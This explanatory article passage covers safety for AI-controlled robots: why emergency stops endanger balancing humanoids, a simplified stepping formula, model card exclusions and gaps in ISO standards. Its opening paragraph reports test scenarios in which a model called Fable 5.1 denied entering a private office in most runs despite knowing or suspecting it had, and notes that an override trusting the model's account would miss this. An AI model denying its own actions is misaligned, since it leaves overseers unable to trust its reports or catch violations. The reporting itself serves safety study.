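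In another scenario, Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected it had. An override with its own position sensor could catch that violation, but would miss it if it relied on the model's account. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the rates are not estimates of how often such failures would happen in a home.

### When stopping is dangerous

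Stopping is a safe fallback for most factory arms. But a two-legged humanoid robot stays upright only because its motors keep making small corrections, so it falls if an emergency stop cuts their power. A 1.7-metre-tall robot could hit someone 1.5 metres away, beyond the 0.89 metres in the factory arm example.

Even with power, a walking humanoid cannot simply freeze. In a standard simplified model of walking, a robot moving at speed v, with its centre of mass at height h, can come to rest by placing its foot a distance

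v√(h/g)

ahead of its centre of mass, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre a second and a height of 0.9 metres, this is about 30 centimetres. If a person's foot or a toolbox is already there, the robot has to step somewhere else or take several shorter steps.

A safety filter for a robot that must actively balance needs a fallback that keeps it upright, such as stepping back and then standing still with the motors running. If the robot is already losing its balance, the safest option may be to crouch or fall away from people. A predictive filter must also end each plan in a state from which the balance controller can keep the robot upright. Which states qualify depends on the floor, the load and the remaining battery charge.

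DeepMind's advice on layers already includes balance control. Its On-Device 2 model card, however, excludes the risks of mobile platforms and whole-body control because the tests mainly used standing two-armed robots. The larger Gemini Robotics 2 model can walk a humanoid across a room. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the reasoning model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume once the area was clear. During such a halt, a controller still has to keep the robot balanced.

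Existing safety standards do not adequately cover robots that balance actively. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, and ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* lists balance recovery, falls and contact during walking among the hazards that neither standard covers.

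ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", whether they move on legs, wheels or something else. It was still a committee draft in June 2026. Novanta, a supplier that belongs to the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 and describes a three-year timeline. On that schedule the standard would be ready in mid-2028, but according to the proposal, companies already use such robots in their facilities.
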